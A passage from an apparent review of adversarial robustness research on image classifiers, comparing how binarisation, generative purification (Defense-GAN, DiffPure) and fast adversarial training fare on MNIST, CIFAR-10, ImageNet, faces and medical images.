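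| | Ordinary network | Network with binarisation | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| L-infinity: median change | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| L-infinity: accuracy at 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% |
| L2: median change | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| L2: accuracy at 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% |
| L0: median change | 9 pixels | 11 pixels | 4 pixels |
| L0: accuracy at 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% |

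Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not do much better than binarisation. The medians support this, but at a budget of exactly 0.3 the adversarially trained network is 24 points ahead. They place little weight on that lead because the network was trained for a budget of 0.3, and rankings can change at a slightly larger one. Their figure for binarisation is well below the 88.6% or more that Tramèr and colleagues reported. Part of that gap probably comes from the attacks, though the networks also differed. Rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so an attack like PGD has no direction to follow. Schott and colleagues used several methods that get around this.

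Under the other norms, most of the protection disappears. Changing four pixels is typically enough to fool the adversarially trained network, fewer than an undefended network requires. Under L2, it is only slightly more robust than the undefended network, which earlier tests had missed. Madry and colleagues had reported that a median L2 change above 5 was needed to fool it, but Schott and colleagues got this down to 1.4 with an attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients.

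Binarisation can even help an L2 attacker. With an L2 budget of 1.5, the squared changes to the pixels can add up to at most 2.25. Turning a black pixel fully white adds 1 to this sum, so the attacker can turn two pixels white. If the network rounds its input, raising a black pixel to 0.5 is enough to make it white. That adds only 0.25, so the attacker can turn nine pixels white within the same budget.

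Schott and colleagues' own classifier has a separate model of how each digit looks, and chooses the digit whose model can best reproduce the image. Without binarisation, it classified 8% of the digits correctly at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and 80% at an L2 budget of 1.5. With binarisation and some minor tuning, its L-infinity accuracy rose to 77% and its L2 accuracy fell to 39%. Binarisation therefore accounted for nearly all of the classifier's L-infinity robustness at 0.3, but roughly halved its L2 robustness.

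A model's mistakes can even count toward a high robustness score. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) examines a simple model that rounds its input and so resists any change below about 0.5 per pixel. Changes within that limit can make people read a digit as a different one. After rounding, the altered image is identical to the original, so the model confidently gives it the old label. A robustness test counts this as a success because it is designed on the assumption that no permitted change can alter the correct answer.

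### Two artificial datasets

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) worked out mathematically how much difference two-valued pixels can make. They compared two artificial datasets in which every image has *d* pixels and a label *y* of +1 or −1.

In the Gaussian model, there is a hidden pattern θ with one number per pixel, typically about 1 in size. An image is the pattern for one class, or its negative for the other, plus random noise:

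$$x=y\,\theta+\sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

The noise level σ may be as high as a small constant times *d*<sup>1/4</sup>, so when there are many pixels, the noise at each one can be much larger than the pattern. One training example is still enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. The learner multiplies that example by its label to get a template *w*. To classify a new image, it multiplies the image by the template pixel by pixel, adds up the products and takes the sign. This works because the pattern's contributions add up across the pixels while the noise largely cancels.

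Robust learning takes many more examples. At the highest noise level, and for moderate budgets, the number *n* needed for low error under L-infinity attack satisfies

$$c_1\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c_2\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are constants. Below the lower limit, no learning method of any kind can do appreciably better than guessing. Schmidt and colleagues prove this with a single change per class, which shifts the images so that the learner can no longer tell the classes apart on the evidence it has. At a fixed budget, an image with four times as many pixels needs about twice as many examples.

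The square root comes from comparing how much the pattern adds to a new image's score with how much an attacker can subtract. The pattern adds about *d*. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction can subtract ε times the sum of the template's absolute values. A template made from one example consists mostly of noise of size σ, so the attacker can subtract about εσ*d*, which is more than *d* if σ is large. Averaging *n* examples reduces the template's noise to σ/√*n* and the attacker's effect to εσ*d*/√*n*. The pattern then adds more than the attacker can subtract once *n* exceeds ε²σ². Since σ² grows like √*d*, the number of examples needed does too.

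The Bernoulli model resembles MNIST in that every pixel has one of two values, written −1 and +1. The hidden pattern also consists of these two values, and each pixel of an image follows it only somewhat more often than not:

$$x_i=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12+\tau\\ -y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } \tfrac12-\tau\end{cases}$$

One example is again enough for ordinary learning, provided that τ is at least a constant times *d*<sup>−1/4</sup>. Robust learning with a linear classifier is again harder. It takes roughly √*d* examples, up to a logarithmic factor, when the perturbation budget is comparable to τ, and no number of examples is enough when the budget exceeds 3τ.

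Thresholding changes this. Let *T* set every pixel to +1 if its value is at least 0, and to −1 otherwise. An attacker with a budget below 1 (0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1) can't move any pixel across zero, so *T* restores the original image exactly. A learner that applies *T* before classifying needs only one example to reach a robust error of at most 1%, the same number as without an attacker.

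Neither dataset contains any texture. Each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours', so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not affect the results. The difference between needing √*d* examples and needing one comes entirely from the values that pixels can take.

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether this carried over to real images by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. Against perturbations of up to 0.1, it came close to the best published robustness even without adversarial training. Madry and colleagues had earlier built in thresholds by hand without success, perhaps because they allowed perturbations of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, thresholds made no significant difference.

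The shortage of training examples may be another reason why CIFAR-10 is hard. An adversarially trained network can learn to classify all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment it classified only 47% of the test images correctly under attack, and about 87% of the unmodified ones. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90%, with little difference between training and test images. Rich textures could be one reason why photographs need more examples, but these experiments do not isolate the effect of texture.

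### Changing the pixel values and keeping the pictures

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of pixel values. Ding and colleagues therefore altered the pixel values within each dataset. To smooth an MNIST digit, they averaged each pixel with its neighbours in a small square and kept the average wherever it was brighter than the original. The strokes stay white and gain a grey halo, which widens as the square grows.

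To saturate a CIFAR-10 photograph, they pushed each colour value *x* away from the middle:

$$\hat x=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12$$

A saturation level of *p* = 2 leaves the image unchanged, higher levels increase the contrast, and an infinite level binarises it. For example, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16. New networks were trained on each version of the data, and the altered images were attacked directly, so saturation does not act as a defence here.

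They treated Fashion-MNIST similarly, using an edge detector to reduce each garment to a black-and-white line drawing. The table shows some of their results, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and the MNIST settings for the rest.

| Version of the data | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
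| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (less contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, binarised | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
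| Fashion-MNIST, original | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

Robust accuracy rises from 43.2% on the original CIFAR-10 to 79.7% on the binarised version, while the same networks' clean accuracy falls from 85.4% to 80.0%. Full binarisation also removes some of the content, as the drop in the first column shows, which makes level 16 the fairer comparison. Ordinary networks still classify 92.9% of the level 16 images correctly, so most of the content must have survived, and robust accuracy is already 79.4%. The attack leaves 98.4% of the network's answers unchanged at this level, so most of the remaining errors also occur without it.

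The MNIST results are the opposite. A halo over 8 by 8 pixels barely affects the clean accuracy of ordinary networks but lowers robust accuracy by 12 points. The halo adds shades of grey to the digit but no texture.

Certified results show the same pattern. Ding and colleagues could only guarantee an error of at most 37.7% under attack on the original MNIST, but this bound fell to 3.0% on binarised MNIST, where the digits look almost the same as the originals.

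A harder dataset is not necessarily a better test of robustness. Line drawings made from Fashion-MNIST images with an edge detector are harder to classify than the original grey garments (88.3% clean accuracy compared with 92.7%), but robust accuracy on them is 21 points higher. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the two-valued pixels. Their other results make this plausible, but the edge detector removes fabric texture as well as the greys, so this comparison alone cannot separate their effects.

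Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising every pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on every version, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied considerably. The same defence could therefore get different results on the same scenes if the camera settings differed.

A classifier's clean accuracy does not show how robust it is. Ding and colleagues illustrate why with images whose pixels are random numbers between 0 and 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5, and in another, on whether the average of all pixels does. Both tasks have a perfect classifier. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.03 can change the answer for only 6% of images in the first task, but for nearly all of them in the second, because the average of 784 random pixels is rarely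 more than 0.03 away from 0.5.

### Explanations that did not hold up

The reason two-valued pixels help so much is less obvious than it seems, at least for networks that don't round their input. Ding and colleagues tested two natural explanations and found that neither was sufficient.

One possible explanation is that an attacker has less room to change a nearly black-and-white image. A mid-grey pixel can become lighter or darker, while a black one can only become lighter, which halves its range. Across all the pixels, this makes the set of permitted changes to a binarised CIFAR-10 image smaller than for an original one by a factor of about 2<sup>2,990</sup>. If this mattered, an attack that could make pixels darker than black or brighter than white should do much more damage. Ding and colleagues tested such an attack. Robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on binarised CIFAR-10 and stayed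 at 95.1% on the original MNIST. Only binarised MNIST lost as much as two points. They therefore rejected this explanation.

The other explanation concerns the distance between classes. Pushing pixels towards black and white moves images further apart, so an attacker must change an image more to make it look like another class. Ding and colleagues measured this distance as the L2 distance from images near the edge of a class to their nearest neighbours in other classes. Across most of their datasets, it rose and fell with robust accuracy. To test whether distance was the cause, they lowered the contrast of the original and binarised MNIST until both had the same distance between classes as a smoothed version. At a distance of 6.85, robust accuracy was 89.6% for the smoothed digits, 94.9% for the original ones and 98.5% for the binarised ones, so distance alone can't explain the differences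 in robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also found that classes in CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet are much better separated than they would be with random labels, so large distances between classes are not peculiar to MNIST.

Thresholding fits the result of the contrast test better. To reach a distance of 6.85, Ding and colleagues multiplied the binarised digits' contrast by 0.79, which turns black into 0.105 and white into 0.895. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise the dark pixels only to 0.405 and lower the light ones only to 0.595, so a threshold at 0.5 still separates them. The smoothed digits have the same distance between classes, but some of their pixels are near the threshold. Ding and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they leave the cause open.

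They also tested whether larger networks or more data would close the gap. On the MNIST versions, robust accuracy on test images stopped improving beyond a standard network size and about 27,000 training images. On CIFAR-10 it was still rising with the full training set, which agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' theory. Binarised CIFAR-10 and binarised MNIST needed different numbers of examples, so the amount of data needed depends on more than whether pixels are two-valued.

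### Digits blended with photographs

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, used another method to separate the effect of the images from that of the task. They blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph in equal parts, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object, so both groups trained on the same kind of image. They enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, so every image had 3,072 input values.

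They summarised each network by the area under its accuracy curve between budgets of 0 and 0.3, relative to its clean accuracy. If *f*(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε, then

$$R=\frac{1}{0.3\,f(0)}\int_0^{0.3}f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A value of 1 means the attack has no effect. The table gives averages over 20 fully trained networks of each kind. The fully connected network has a single hidden layer and, unlike ResNet-50, does not scan the image with filters.

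| Pictures | Task | ResNet-50 | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digit | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blended | Digit | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Object | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Blended | Object | 0.08 | 0.02 |

On the blended images, networks that classify digits are much more robust than networks that classify objects. The histogram of pixel values is the same for both tasks, so robustness also depends on what the network has to detect. A digit's bold strokes are presumably harder to hide than the finer differences between, say, a cat and a dog.

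In the other comparison, robustness falls by about half from plain to blended digits, and a rough calculation suggests that the background's texture probably explains little of this drop. Blending puts a textured photograph behind the digit, but it also halves the digit's contrast, so an attack of 0.3 on a blended digit is as strong as one of 0.6 on a plain digit. If contrast were the only effect, *R* would be at least half of its MNIST value, or 0.29 for ResNet-50 and 0.16 for the fully connected network. The measured values are 0.30 and 0.15.

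Kunhardt and colleagues did not use adversarial training, so their results show how quickly undefended networks fail. They also used only the one-step attack, and a stronger one might change the sizes of the differences.

### The number of pixels

MNIST images are also small, and Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, argue that this can protect a network. Their argument is based on the gap *g* = *D* − *d* between the number of pixels *D* and the intrinsic dimension *d*. Training does not constrain how a network behaves in the *g* directions along which the images never vary. An attacker can exploit those directions with changes that mean nothing to a person, such as faint marks on an empty background.

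For a simple two-layer network with ordinary training and classes of similar size, they prove that an attack of this kind succeeds with an L-infinity change of at most about

$$\frac{d\,\sqrt{\log g}}{g\,\tau}$$

up to a constant. Here τ measures how far clusters of images lie apart in the directions that carry no information. As the gap *g* grows, the required change shrinks towards zero.

To test this on MNIST, Haldar and colleagues added a plain grey border to the digits. A border three pixels wide increases the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156 but adds no information about the digit. The wider the border, the smaller the attack needed. The same was true of Fashion-MNIST. They also trained networks to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of churches at three resolutions. Between 64 by 64 and 320 by 320 pixels, the estimated intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8 and clean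 accuracy stayed at about 99%, but the networks were easier to attack at the higher resolutions.

A result at 28 by 28 pixels may therefore make an undefended network look more robust than it is, whatever the images show. But the gap between the number of input values and the intrinsic dimension can't explain why networks are more robust on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. In Kunhardt and colleagues' experiment, both datasets had 3,072 input values. Haldar and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension at 13 for MNIST and 28 for CIFAR-10, so the gaps are almost equal, yet ResNet-50 was about four times as robust on MNIST. Kunhardt and colleagues suspect that MNIST's low-dimensional structure helps, but Haldar and colleagues' formula implies that a smaller intrinsic dimension makes the attack easier.

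The theory also covers only ordinary training. Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training closes the gap by showing the network examples in every direction. If so, the number of pixels would matter less for defended networks.

### Grey levels or texture

Several of these experiments change robustness a great deal without adding or removing texture. Grey halos and a plain border both lower it. Saturation at level 16 raises it by 36 points and leaves most of a photograph's layout in place, though it exaggerates small differences near mid-grey and flattens those in very bright or dark areas. Together with the theory, these experiments make a strong case that the distribution of pixel values matters for L-infinity robustness.

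The claim that texture reduces robustness is an inference from the fact that models tend to be less robust on datasets with more texture. Texture and grey levels usually occur together in photographs, because cloth, fur and grass consist of many intermediate shades. It is therefore reasonable to expect defences to do worse on textured images, but texture may not be the cause. Some evidence points the other way. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect adversarial robustness, reports that training data with a more diverse range of frequencies, from coarse to fine detail, lead to lower adversarial risk.

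A direct test would vary the texture and hold the pixel values fixed. For instance, one could fill thick digits with a fine black-and-white weave and compare them with digits whose black and white pixels are equal in number but arranged in solid blocks. Binarisation would protect both sets equally well at a budget of 0.3. If adversarially trained networks were still less robust on the woven digits, the pattern would be responsible. Repeating the comparison with many shades of grey would show whether texture matters more once thresholds no longer help.

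EMNIST deserves the same suspicion as MNIST, because an L-infinity defence can round pixels to black or white on both. This shortcut mostly fails on Fashion-MNIST because its garments are grey, even though they show little texture. Rounding gives no comparable advantage on CelebA, whose colour photographs use the full range of values.

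## Whether defences that work on digits and faces work on other images

Rounding pixels to black or white plainly suits digits, and few people would expect it to protect photographs. Another defence, which sounds more general, replaces each image with the most similar normal-looking image before it is classified. This defence did very well on digits and faces, so its record on photographs is a good test of whether such results carry over.

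### Replacing an image with one from a generator

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built this idea on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks that learn together. The generator *G* turns a short list of random numbers *z* into an image, while the other network tries to tell generated images from real ones. After training on clean digits, the generator should be able to draw almost any normal digit and little else. To classify an image *x*, Defense-GAN searches for the list of numbers whose image comes closest to it:

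$$z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|_2^2$$

The search starts from ten random lists of numbers and improves each one in 200 small steps. The classifier then receives the generated image instead of *x*. The generator should be unable to reproduce an attacker's changes to *x*, so the generated image should not contain them.

Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image it can find among those its generator can produce, then classifies the replacement. The generator therefore has to reproduce clean images well and attacks badly. Digits suit this defence because they have an empty background and vary in few ways (Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 dimensions). The two requirements conflict even on MNIST. When Samangouei and colleagues lengthened the search for the closest image from 25 steps to 1,600, accuracy on clean digits rose from 92.7% to 99.6%. Accuracy on attacked digits peaked at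 93.3% with 400 steps and then fell to 90.8%, because a longer search also reproduces some of the attack.

Samangouei and colleagues warned that the defence depends on how good the generator is. They tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the task was to tell men from women. Li and Ji later ran the same code on CIFAR-10 in *Defense-VAE* (2018). The table gives averages over several classifiers. A white-box attacker knows the classifier and the defence. A black-box attacker can only query the classifier, and develops the attack on a substitute network trained on the classifier's outputs.

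| | Clean accuracy, no defence | Defense-GAN, white-box attacks | Defense-GAN, black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1% | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0% | 82.6% | 49.1% |
| CelebA | 95.2% | 87.4% | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6% | 41.0% | 16.3% |

The comparison puts CIFAR-10 at a disadvantage, because most of these attacks had a budget of 0.3 on every dataset. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that people can often still read a digit after changes of 0.3, whereas changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. But one of the three white-box attacks has no such budget and instead looks for a small L2 change. Under that attack, Defense-GAN's average on CIFAR-10 was even lower, at 36.6%.

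The generator seems to be the main problem. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) shows images that Defense-GAN rebuilt after an attack too faint to see. The rebuilding damaged the images more than the attack had, leaving the objects in them unrecognisable.

Faces may have fared better than CIFAR-10 images because every CelebA image shows the same kind of object in the same place, and the task has only two answers. A generator can draw the wrong person and still get the sex right, but if it blurs a cat, the result may look like a dog. Image size does not explain the difference, since the CelebA images measured 64 by 64 pixels and had four times as many input values as CIFAR-10 images. Intrinsic dimension is not an obvious explanation either, because some estimates are about the same for the two datasets.

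Li and Ji's own defence, which doesn't use a GAN, also works much better on digits and faces than on CIFAR-10. It compresses each image to 128 numbers and rebuilds a clean version from them. Under white-box attacks, the best variant averaged 97.6% accuracy on MNIST and 94.4% on CelebA, but only 50.4% on CIFAR-10.

### How much of the success on digits was real

Black-box attacks did more damage to Defense-GAN than white-box attacks, especially on Fashion-MNIST, which is a warning sign because black-box attackers know less. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains that this often happens when a defence hides the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change each pixel. The adversarial examples still exist, but the usual attacks can't find them.

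Athalye and colleagues first tested the principle behind Defense-GAN. They searched the images that the generator can produce for ones that looked like a given digit but fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it exactly. They succeeded for every digit they tried, with changes only about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network.

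This attack failed against the actual program, because the program's search for a replacement image is imperfect and often settles on a slightly different one. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran the defence as usual, but calculated how to change the pixels as if it left the image unchanged. This approximation reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%. The changes were fairly large, with an L2 size of up to about 4, compared with the 1.5 that Schott and colleagues allowed. Still, any remaining robustness came from flaws in the search, not from the idea of replacing images.

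A defence called PixelDefend applied nearly the same idea to CIFAR-10 with another kind of generator. Its inventors reported 46% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this accuracy to 9%. They studied nine defences, seven of which hid the gradient. Of those seven, the six tested on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh, Defense-GAN, was tested on MNIST, and they broke it only partially. The attacks used different norms and budgets, so this is only a hint that weak defences look stronger on digits.

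Thermometer encoding, another of the nine, applies thresholds to photographs. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, they reduced the reported accuracy from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training alone. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues, who found that thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

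### Why attackers test the larger dataset

When a defence claimed to work on MNIST and on another dataset, Athalye and colleagues attacked it only on the larger one. They do not argue for this rule, beyond calling MNIST a much easier task than CIFAR-10, but two of them had given a reason a year earlier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Methods that their inventors had tested only on MNIST typically failed on CIFAR in one of three ways:

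- They could not produce an accurate classifier at all.
- They missed even the simplest one-step attack.
- They were easier to defeat than the other methods in the study.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that results on MNIST alone were not enough to evaluate a defence. They considered CIFAR a reasonable test at the time and expected that better defences would need harder tests such as ImageNet.

The rule also saves effort. A defence that fails on photographs does not work in general, whatever its results on digits, and success on MNIST adds little evidence for a defence that already works on photographs. The rule is a poor one for finding out why a defence fails, because the cause can be easier to find on a simple dataset.

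The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues discusses MNIST mainly in terms of how much an attacker may change an image. They recommend raising this budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and plotting the whole curve. The budget at which this should happen depends on the dataset, but 0.5 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, is always enough, because the attacker can then turn every image the same plain grey. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so no defence can truly require a larger median change.

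These checks can expose a faulty attack on MNIST in very little computing time, but they can't show whether a defence will also work on photographs. For defences meant to be general, Carlini and colleagues suggest also testing on rotations, random noise and common corruptions, without training on any of them.

### Purifying faces and purifying photographs

Better generators have since revived the idea behind Defense-GAN. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images by removing a little of the noise at a time. Their defence, DiffPure, first adds noise to the attacked image *x*<sub>a</sub>:

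$$x(t)=\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\;x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;\epsilon$$

Here ε is random noise and *t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost all noise), while α falls from 1 towards 0. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Adding too little noise leaves the attack in place, but adding too much means the model has to generate the picture itself, possibly one from a different class.

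Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CelebA-HQ faces, where the classifier had to detect eyeglasses, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table compares results from two of their attacks. The first is an approximate attack that treats purification as if it left the image unchanged, as in the attack on Defense-GAN. It averages over repeated runs because the noise is random. The second is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks from Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, and here it had access to the full gradient of the purification. For faces, the table gives results at the noise level with the best robust accuracy. For each of the other datasets, it gives results for one classifier.

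| | Possible answers | Budget | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ, eyeglasses | 2 | 16/255 | Approximate | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | Approximate | 89.0% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4/255 | AutoAttack | 71.2% | 44.4% |

DiffPure keeps 97% of its clean accuracy on faces but only 62% on ImageNet, even though the attacker's perturbation budget on ImageNet is a quarter as large. Part of the difference comes from the attacks, because faces were tested with an approximate attack and ImageNet with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scores 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under the approximate attack, so its figure for faces would probably fall too. The number of classes also matters, since an attacker on ImageNet can succeed by pushing an image into any of 999 wrong classes,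 many of them similar to the right one.

The noise levels suggest another reason. Nie and colleagues set *t* to 0.5 for the faces and 0.15 for ImageNet. With the usual noise schedule for this type of model, the noisy face combines the original image at a weight of 0.28 with noise at a weight of 0.96. For ImageNet, the weights are 0.89 and 0.46. The attack on the faces is four times as large as the attack on ImageNet, but only about 60% as strong relative to the noise once these weights are applied.

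A face survives so much noise because the model has already learned what most of the picture looks like, including that there are two eyes, roughly where they are, and what glasses look like around them. Even a faint trace of the original can then be enough to determine whether the model draws glasses. On ImageNet, the model has to infer the object's identity, position and orientation from the noisy image. Some classes also differ only in details such as the markings of a dog's coat, which even moderate noise can hide. Nie and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. One could do so by shifting and rotating the faces, retraining both networks, and checking whether the best noise level falls.

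A good generator is not enough on its own to defend a classifier, even on faces. Nie and colleagues chose CelebA-HQ for this comparison because two strong older generators perform well on it. When they used one of these, a modern GAN, to find the closest image it could generate to each attacked face, much as Defense-GAN does, the classifier got only 10.8% of the attacked faces right. Defense-GAN's average accuracy on CelebA had been 87.4%, mostly against attacks allowed to make changes almost five times as large. The tasks and generators differ, but the size of the drop suggests that the older tests on faces used attacks that were too weak.

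Adversarial training shows a similar gap between digits and photographs. The most robust MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.3%. In 2022, Nie and colleagues listed the best results for adversarially trained networks as 68.6% on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and 39.3% on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255. Both budgets are far smaller than the 0.3 customary on MNIST.

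The MNIST result could also mislead researchers about which methods to pursue, because the defence that did best in Croce and Hein's comparison had been trained so that its robustness could be proved. A year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had written that the best defences without such proofs often seemed to be orders of magnitude more robust than defences with them.

More training data helps on photographs, as the theory of Schmidt and colleagues suggests. In the CIFAR-10 results collected by Nie and colleagues, one method reached 59.2% with the standard training images and 62.1% with extra images. This improvement is small compared with the gap between CIFAR-10 and MNIST results.

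### Small medical images with fine texture

CIFAR-10 can hide weaknesses too. Adversarial training is slow because it runs a many-step attack on every training image, so researchers have developed fast versions that take a single step. These versions can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes very good at resisting the one-step attack but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones.

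In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on one-step attacks with a fixed budget of 8/255. Under one-step attacks, it classified 91% of images correctly at a budget of 5/255 but only 38% at 3/255. Under a many-step attack at 3/255, its accuracy was 0.2%. The network had learned to classify images correctly at about the budget used in training, but had become unreliable at smaller budgets.

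Their own method, SORA, varies its step size. It compares the gradient before and after each step to estimate the curvature of the network's error, and takes smaller steps where the curvature is higher. Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with earlier fast methods on ordinary photographs and two medical datasets. PathMNIST contains colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and TissueMNIST contains grayscale images of kidney cells in eight. Both use MNIST's format of 28 by 28 pixels, but tissue fills the frame in PathMNIST's images, with no single object on an empty background.

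The table compares SORA with N-FGSM, an earlier method that adds random noise before its single step. All budgets are 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results are for a ten-step PGD attack and the others are for AutoAttack.

| | N-FGSM: clean | N-FGSM: robust | SORA: clean | SORA: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 48.7% | 79.9% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.4% | 15.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| PathMNIST | 74.9% | 1.9% | 84.9% | 35.5% |

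On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy did not show which method was better. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM and AAER, which both do well on standard datasets, lose almost all their robustness, and each scores 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues also report a pronounced gap between methods on TissueMNIST.

They name finer texture as one reason the medical datasets are hard, along with classes that are closer together and very unequal in size. Their experiments do not separate these causes. ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs in 100 classes of equal size, also has finer textures than CIFAR-10, yet N-FGSM trails SORA by only three points there, so texture alone is unlikely to explain the collapse. Smoothing the textures in PathMNIST and retraining both methods would show how much texture contributes.

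The comparison also somewhat favours SORA, because Teymourian and colleagues used PathMNIST to choose two of its settings, while the other methods kept settings from earlier papers. When they later tuned several of the other methods on PathMNIST, the best version of AAER reached 32.6% accuracy under the ten-step attack, compared with 45.6% for SORA. That gap is 13 points instead of 34, though the two gaps were measured under different attacks. Several other settings of AAER gave exactly 18.6% both with and without an attack, apparently because the network named the most common class for every image, which makes it useless as a classifier even though attacks don't lower its accuracy.

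On PathMNIST, SORA's accuracy under the ten-step attack ranged from 19.9% to 46.9% depending on its settings. Across the same settings on CIFAR-10, it stayed between 44.9% and 49.6%. SORA nearly always took the largest permitted step on CIFAR-10, so experiments there could hardly test how well it chooses the step. Small images can still make a demanding test, since experiments on PathMNIST take about as little compute as those on CIFAR-10 and revealed a failure that did not appear there.

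### What a failure on MNIST can show

If a defence fails on MNIST despite the dataset's advantages, that raises doubts about whether it would work on harder datasets. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) use this argument to defend MNIST as a benchmark in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They wanted a single network to resist L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, the last of which limit the sum of the changes to all pixels. Separate MNIST networks could already resist each kind.

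"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" proves that one classifier cannot always be both accurate and robust to adversarial changes. In its artificial dataset, each example has one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. It also has many weak features, which are mostly noise but lean slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with an average lean of 0.03. Their sum then averages 300 in the right direction, with noise of about 100, so it predicts the label well.

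An L-infinity attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the sum of the weak features from 300 to −300, but can't flip the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can reduce the sum of the weak ones only to 298. A classifier can therefore resist either attacker alone if it uses the right features. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier does better than guessing when its error is averaged over both attacks. The result doesn't depend on texture or on two-valued pixels.

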